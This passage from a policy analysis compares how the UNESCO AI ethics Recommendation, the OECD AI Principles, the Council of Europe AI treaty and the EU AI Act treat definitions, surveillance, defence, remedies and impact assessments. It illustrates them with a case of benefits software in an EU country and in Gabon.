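The United Nations itself is a newer competitor to UNESCO. Its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is open to all member states, first met in Geneva in July 2026. Organisations and individuals had made more than 1,500 written submissions, according to the ITU (2026), the UN's telecommunications agency.

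In its submission, the OECD urged the Dialogue to avoid duplication and to build on "internationally agreed references". It then listed only its own references: its definition of an AI system, method of classifying systems, framework for reporting incidents and recent work on AI agents. When asked which existing initiatives the Dialogue should connect with, it described GPAI and a reporting scheme for AI developers that it had helped the G7 create. It did not name UNESCO or the Recommendation anywhere.

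This may be less of a slight than it looks. The form allowed 300 words for each answer, and most organisations would use them to describe their own work. The OECD also says on its website that it collaborates closely with the UN and its agencies. Still, the question about existing initiatives was the obvious place to mention a text that all of UNESCO's members had adopted. The OECD in effect proposed to end duplication by having others use what it had already made.

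UNESCO does not appear to have published its own submission, but as a UN agency it has other ways to make its views known. It and the ITU lead the working group of more than 40 UN entities that wrote a United Nations white paper on AI governance. The paper noted calls for the many international efforts to become more coherent.

The Dialogue could still take over part of UNESCO's role. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) argues that the UN's advantage over the G7, the OECD and the AI summits is that it includes every country on formally equal terms. Until recently UNESCO could claim much the same advantage. The center also points out that so many members find it hard to agree on anything of substance. UNESCO's members have already agreed on a text, whereas the Dialogue will only begin to look for common understandings at its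 second session, in New York in May 2027.

### When duplication helps

Some overlap is useful because work can continue in one forum while politics blocks another. Despite their criticism, Roberts and colleagues do not want a single world authority for AI. They argue that governments would struggle to agree on one, that its mandate would soon be out of date, and that a handful of new specialised bodies could make the fragmentation worse. They point to climate policy, where the focus moved after the failed Copenhagen summit of 2009 from building a central system to encouraging action by local governments and private companies. They advise keeping the existing bodies and coordinating them better, with the OECD as a stopgap source of expertise on AI's economic and social effects, but concede that some states might ignore an organisation with so many European members.

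Turobov, Coyle and Harding, in *Moving beyond competition*, go further and see little conflict at all. They analysed 714 policy documents from the UN, NATO, the World Trade Organization and the OECD, and found that the four organizations' approaches to AI mostly complemented one another. This is weaker evidence about UNESCO, which appears only in passing. NATO and the World Trade Organization also have such different jobs that their documents were unlikely to clash, and documents cannot show whether two secretariats are asking the same ministry for the same information.

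The insurance argument fits the American case well. The United States was not a member of UNESCO when UNESCO adopted the Recommendation, but it had already accepted the OECD's principles and will still be committed to them after it leaves UNESCO again. Its quarrel with UNESCO therefore does not take it out of international work on AI altogether.

Poorer countries have much less support to fall back on. If budget cuts slow UNESCO's work in Africa, the OECD cannot easily replace it, because most African governments have no seat there and GPAI has only one member south of the Sahara. The OECD's new toolkit could help fill the gap, and for those countries a second source of advice may be worth the extra paperwork.

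## Where the instruments agree and where they differ

The four texts rarely contradict one another. They share most of their principles and differ mainly in scope, precision and legal force. This consistency makes extra paperwork easier to justify. Being able to reuse the same work would also help, but whether officials can do so is less clear and depends on what each assessment method covers.

### What counts as AI

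The OECD, the treaty and the AI Act define an AI system in nearly the same way. Since 2023 the OECD has defined it as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Article 2 of the treaty repeats this almost word for word, and LexBlog, a network of legal blogs, notes that the drafters took it from the OECD. Article 3(1) of the AI Act has the same core but makes autonomy part of the definition, while the OECD and the treaty add in a separate sentence that systems vary in how autonomous and adaptive they are. According to the European Commission's *Recital 12*, part of its online guide to the Act, lawmakers stayed close to the work of international organisations to give legal certainty and help rules converge.

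UNESCO chose not to fix a definition of AI, explaining in paragraph 2 of its Recommendation that any definition would have to change with the technology. It instead describes systems that process information "in a way that resembles intelligent behaviour". The OECD had to revise its own definition after four years, which supports UNESCO's reasoning. But a legislator could not copy UNESCO's description into a law, because companies and courts need to know which products the law covers.

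The difference matters most for simple software. *Recital 12* excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people, whereas UNESCO's description is loose enough to include some of them. Even the EU's boundary is not sharp. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, lists types of AI for the bodies that certify products. The list includes expert systems, which reason from knowledge that people have encoded.

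### Social scoring and mass surveillance

Paragraph 26 of the UNESCO Recommendation says that AI "should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". It gives no exceptions but does not define either term.

The AI Act is narrower and more exact. Article 5(1)(c) bans scoring people on their behaviour or personal characteristics if the score leads to unfavourable treatment that is disproportionate, unjustified or unrelated to the context in which the data was generated or collected. The Act has no general ban on mass surveillance, but it prohibits building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or security cameras (Article 5(1)(e)). It also limits police use of live facial recognition in public places to certain purposes, such as finding missing people or preventing a terrorist attack (Article 5(1)(h)).

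The treaty bans neither practice, but Article 16(4) requires each party to assess whether it needs a moratorium or ban on certain uses of AI. The OECD AI Principles mention neither practice.

A European police force could therefore use live facial recognition lawfully under the AI Act and still go against a strict reading of UNESCO's paragraph 26. This is the closest the texts come to a conflict. But the Act permits this use and does not require it, so a government can respect both texts by forbidding it.

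### National security and defence

The two European texts largely leave out military and national security uses of AI. Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Article 3 of the Council of Europe treaty excludes national defence and lets parties exempt activities that protect their national security, on the understanding that these activities still comply with international law, including human rights law.

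The UNESCO Recommendation has no exclusion for defence. Under paragraph 36, people should not, as a rule, cede life and death decisions to AI systems. On a plain reading, this applies to choosing military targets as well as treating patients. The OECD AI Principles have no exclusion for defence either, but they do not cover life and death decisions.

A defence ministry could reply that paragraph 1 limits the Recommendation to issues within UNESCO's mandate, which does not obviously include weapons. Few armed forces have probably changed their plans because of the Recommendation. A national defence policy that cited paragraph 36 would be evidence that the broader scope matters.

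### Environment, gender, culture and education

UNESCO's text goes furthest beyond the other instruments on the subjects closest to its mandate. It devotes 28 paragraphs to the environment, gender, culture, and education and research.

| Subject | UNESCO Recommendation | OECD AI Principles | Framework Convention | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | Assess energy use and carbon footprint; do not use AI where the harm is disproportionate (paras 84–86) | Environmental sustainability as a general aim (1.1) | Sustainable development in the preamble | Voluntary codes (Art. 95); energy data for general-purpose models (Annex XI) |
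| Gender | Public funds, national action plans and support for women in AI (paras 87–93) | Reducing gender inequality as a general aim (1.1) | Respect for gender equality (Art. 10) | Checks for bias in data (Art. 10); voluntary codes (Art. 95) |
| Culture | Endangered languages, artists' training and visibility of local content (paras 94–100) | No specific provision | No specific provision | No specific provision |
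| Education | AI literacy, ethics teaching, limits on monitoring pupils, and research (paras 101–111) | Skills for work and daily life (2.4) | Digital literacy and skills (Art. 20) | Admissions and exam systems are high-risk (Annex III); ban on most emotion recognition in schools (Art. 5) |

Much of the difference comes from the organisations' mandates. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024) says that the treaty does not expressly regulate economic and market matters. *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the AI Act as reproduced in AGORA's database of AI laws, begins with the aim of improving the EU's internal market.

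The AI Act and UNESCO's Recommendation complement each other most clearly on education. A French university that uses AI to select applicants will have to follow the Act's rules for high-risk systems. The Act contains little about what students should learn about AI, which the Recommendation covers at length. UNESCO is almost alone in addressing culture, but a recommendation to make local music easier to find will have little effect if streaming companies ignore it.

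### Remedies and enforcement

All four texts support letting people challenge harmful decisions. UNESCO's paragraph 38 says that people should have access to the reasons for a decision affecting their rights, and be able to put their case to a staff member who can correct the decision. Under paragraph 55, governments should investigate harm and provide redress through "strong enforcement mechanisms". The OECD's principle 1.3 calls for information that allows people to challenge an AI system's output.

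The treaty would make similar ideas legally binding. Under Article 14, parties must provide accessible and effective remedies, give affected people enough information to contest decisions, and let them complain to the competent authorities. Article 26 requires parties to have effective ways of overseeing compliance.

The AI Act lets anyone complain to a supervisory authority about a suspected breach (Article 85). People significantly affected by decisions based on most listed high-risk systems can ask for an explanation (Article 86). Public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can obtain documents about a system. Under the Digital Omnibus, they must request these from the supervisory authority, which must provide access without undue delay. The Act does not provide compensation, so a person who has lost money would need to rely on other laws.

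UNESCO asks governments to create the kind of powers that the AI Act creates directly. A country can endorse the Recommendation without acting on it, but one that enforces the Act well will have done much of what paragraph 55 recommends, at least for high-risk systems.

### Shared principles and different mechanisms

Academic research also finds more agreement on principles than on how to apply them. Güzelergene, Cinar and Nayir (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Ethics*, compared five documents: the UNESCO Recommendation, the European Commission's 2019 expert guidelines, a 2023 OECD progress report, a 2020 European Parliament study, and a 2020 Council of Europe text on a legal framework for AI. Two researchers independently sorted passages by theme, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.85 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

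Güzelergene and colleagues found transparency, responsibility and trustworthiness in all five documents. To achieve them, UNESCO proposed education and training, the OECD voluntary coordination, the two EU institutions binding rules, and the Council of Europe human rights law. The researchers call the difference between shared principles and practice an "ethical implementation gap" and attribute it to "incompatible mechanisms".

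The evidence does not support the word "incompatible". A government can train its officials and fine companies at the same time. The documents also differ in kind, and a progress report naturally discusses implementation differently from a set of ethical guidelines. The high kappa shows that the two researchers applied their categories consistently, but not that the categories capture the most important differences. The researchers acknowledge that the documents predate the AI Act and that they collected no evidence on how governments or companies apply the principles. The documents also predate the final text of the treaty.

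Agreement on principles does not show that UNESCO influenced the binding texts. The treaty's explanatory report, in its account of the negotiations, confirms only that UNESCO took part. In the text published by the Council of the European Union, recital 7 of the AI Act lists the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, its declaration on digital rights and the 2019 expert guidelines as reference points, but not the UNESCO Recommendation. Negotiating drafts could show whether UNESCO's delegates changed any of the treaty's wording.

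The wording of the four texts allows a government to comply with all of them at once. Courts and supervisory authorities could still find a conflict in a particular case, but they have had little opportunity to do so yet.

### Applying the treaty to companies through the AI Act

The EU's ratification of the treaty shows how compliance with one text can count towards another. In its declaration on private actors under Article 3(1)(b), published by Overheid.nl, the EU undertook to apply Chapters II to VI of the treaty "through the implementation of" the AI Act. These chapters include the general principles, remedies and risk management. The treaty asks parties to "adopt or maintain" measures, so existing laws can count.

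The treaty covers any AI system that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, whereas the AI Act places few duties on systems outside its risk tiers. The declaration allows for this difference by adding that other EU laws may also help to carry out the treaty. Data protection and equality law could fill part of the gap. If the treaty enters into force, its Conference of the Parties could examine whether these laws fill enough of it.

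UNESCO has no comparable arrangement. No text establishes that a country complying with the AI Act or the treaty has also followed the Recommendation, but the country can describe the same laws in its four-yearly reports to UNESCO.

### Unemployment benefits in an EU country

An employment agency in an EU country might want to buy software to help decide who receives unemployment benefits. One of UNESCO's case studies for EU regulators, listed by the European Commission, covers this subject.

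The agency first has to establish whether the software is AI. The United Nations University distinguishes rules-based automation from systems that use statistics or machine learning. A program that only applies a formula from the benefits law would normally fall outside the AI Act, even if its results harmed claimants. Software that learned from past cases and recommended whether to grant, reduce or stop a payment would be AI, and Annex III, point 5(a), classes such systems as high-risk.

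For a system of this kind, the agency could use all four organisations' work:

| Method or text | Who acts | What they examine | Binding? | From when? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO's Ethical Impact Assessment (EIA) | The agency, if it or the government chooses | Whether AI is appropriate; effects on rights, poverty, gender and the environment; public participation | No | Already available |
| HUDERIA | The agency or supplier, if it chooses | Risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout the system's life | No | Already usable; further parts under development in late 2025 |
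| AI Act's fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) | The agency, as the user of the system | How and how long the agency will use it, who could suffer harm, human oversight and complaints | Yes | 2 December 2027; later for many existing systems |
| OECD AI Principles | The agency and its supplier | Fairness, transparency, safety and accountability, with no set form | No | Since 2019 |

UNESCO's method is most useful before the agency buys an AI system, because following it might lead the agency to hire more caseworkers instead. Under paragraph 57 of the Recommendation, public authorities should consider whether using AI is appropriate at all, and should prohibit uses that would violate human rights. Paragraph 53 calls for external review and, where appropriate, publication of the assessment. Paragraph 62 names welfare and calls for independent oversight of a system's social and economic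 effects.

HUDERIA can then help with the design. The Council of Europe's *CAI Concludes with Final Plenary Meeting* (2025) describes HUDERIA's first set of resources as structured questions, explanations and examples that cover a system from design to retirement. The Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2025) mentions a trial with Ukrainian start-ups and a training workshop in Romania based on a cybercrime case. Neither shows how well the method would work in a benefits office. Article 16 of the treaty would require parties to ensure that risks are assessed, but would not require them to use HUDERIA.

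The FRIA is the only one of these assessments the agency will have to carry out. Public bodies must complete it before they start using most listed high-risk systems, according to Springlex's *Article 27 Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems* (2024), an online copy of the legal text. The agency must also send the results to the supervisory authority.

The starting date depends on when the system reaches the market. If the software first reaches the market after 2 December 2027, the agency must do the FRIA before using it. Software already on the market by then comes under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly, except that suppliers and public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A claimant facing an older system could therefore wait more than three years from now for these rules to protect her.

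The OECD principles add no further form to fill in, but the OECD's research covers a harm of the present system that an agency would miss if it considered only what might go wrong with the software. *Using AI to manage minimum income benefits and unemployment assistance*, an OECD paper based on desk research, surveys and interviews, points out that many people never claim the means-tested benefits they are entitled to. AI could help to reach them and pay them sooner.

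Much of the information could serve all these purposes. The agency needs to describe the software, identify the people it affects, examine the risks and explain how claimants can complain, and it should only have to gather these facts once. EU law expressly provides for only some of this reuse. Since the Digital Omnibus, it has let users refer to, or copy from, their data protection impact assessment in the FRIA, but the amended article does not mention UNESCO's EIA or HUDERIA. In similar cases, Article 27(2) also allows users to rely on an earlier FRIA or on the supplier's impact assessments, which might include an EIA.

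UNESCO hoped that its method would help, and ITU's *United Nations Activities on Artificial Intelligence (AI) 2024* records that the training project was to study how tools such as the EIA could support EU supervisors. The EU's AI Office has to produce a template for the FRIA, and the simplest next step would be for the organisations to publish a table matching the template's questions to their own. The claim that following one method makes the next much easier is plausible but unproven. A better test of it than the table would be for one agency to complete all three assessments and record how many hours each took and which problems only one of them found.

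### The same software in Gabon

Gabon belongs to UNESCO but not to the other three organisations, and it has not signed the Council of Europe's treaty. If its government bought the same software, it could use UNESCO's EIA to examine the same questions about rights, poverty and oversight, but it would have no duty to do so and no deadline. A claimant challenging a decision would have to rely on Gabonese law.

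Gabon could still use HUDERIA, consult the OECD's research on social security and adopt parts of the AI Act in its own law. It would need an invitation to join the treaty, according to the European Commission (2025).

The AI Act offers Gabonese claimants little direct protection. Article 2(1)(a) applies according to where a supplier sells its system, as reproduced in *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. A French company that sold the software only in Gabon would therefore not normally come under this rule. In paragraph 120, UNESCO tries to close this gap by asking companies from countries with ethical standards for AI to respect those standards when they export, but it cannot compel them.

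If the company also sold the software in the EU, the Gabonese ministry could ask the company for the technical documentation and test results it had prepared under the AI Act. This would save work, but it would not replace a local assessment. Software trained on French employment records might make serious mistakes about people in Libreville who have worked mainly for cash and have few official records.

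In Gabon, most of the international AI guidance the government has endorsed comes from UNESCO's text, whereas in an EU country the text mainly adds questions to a legal process. The case for UNESCO would be much stronger if a country in Gabon's position had completed an ethical impact assessment and then changed, delayed or abandoned an AI system as a result.
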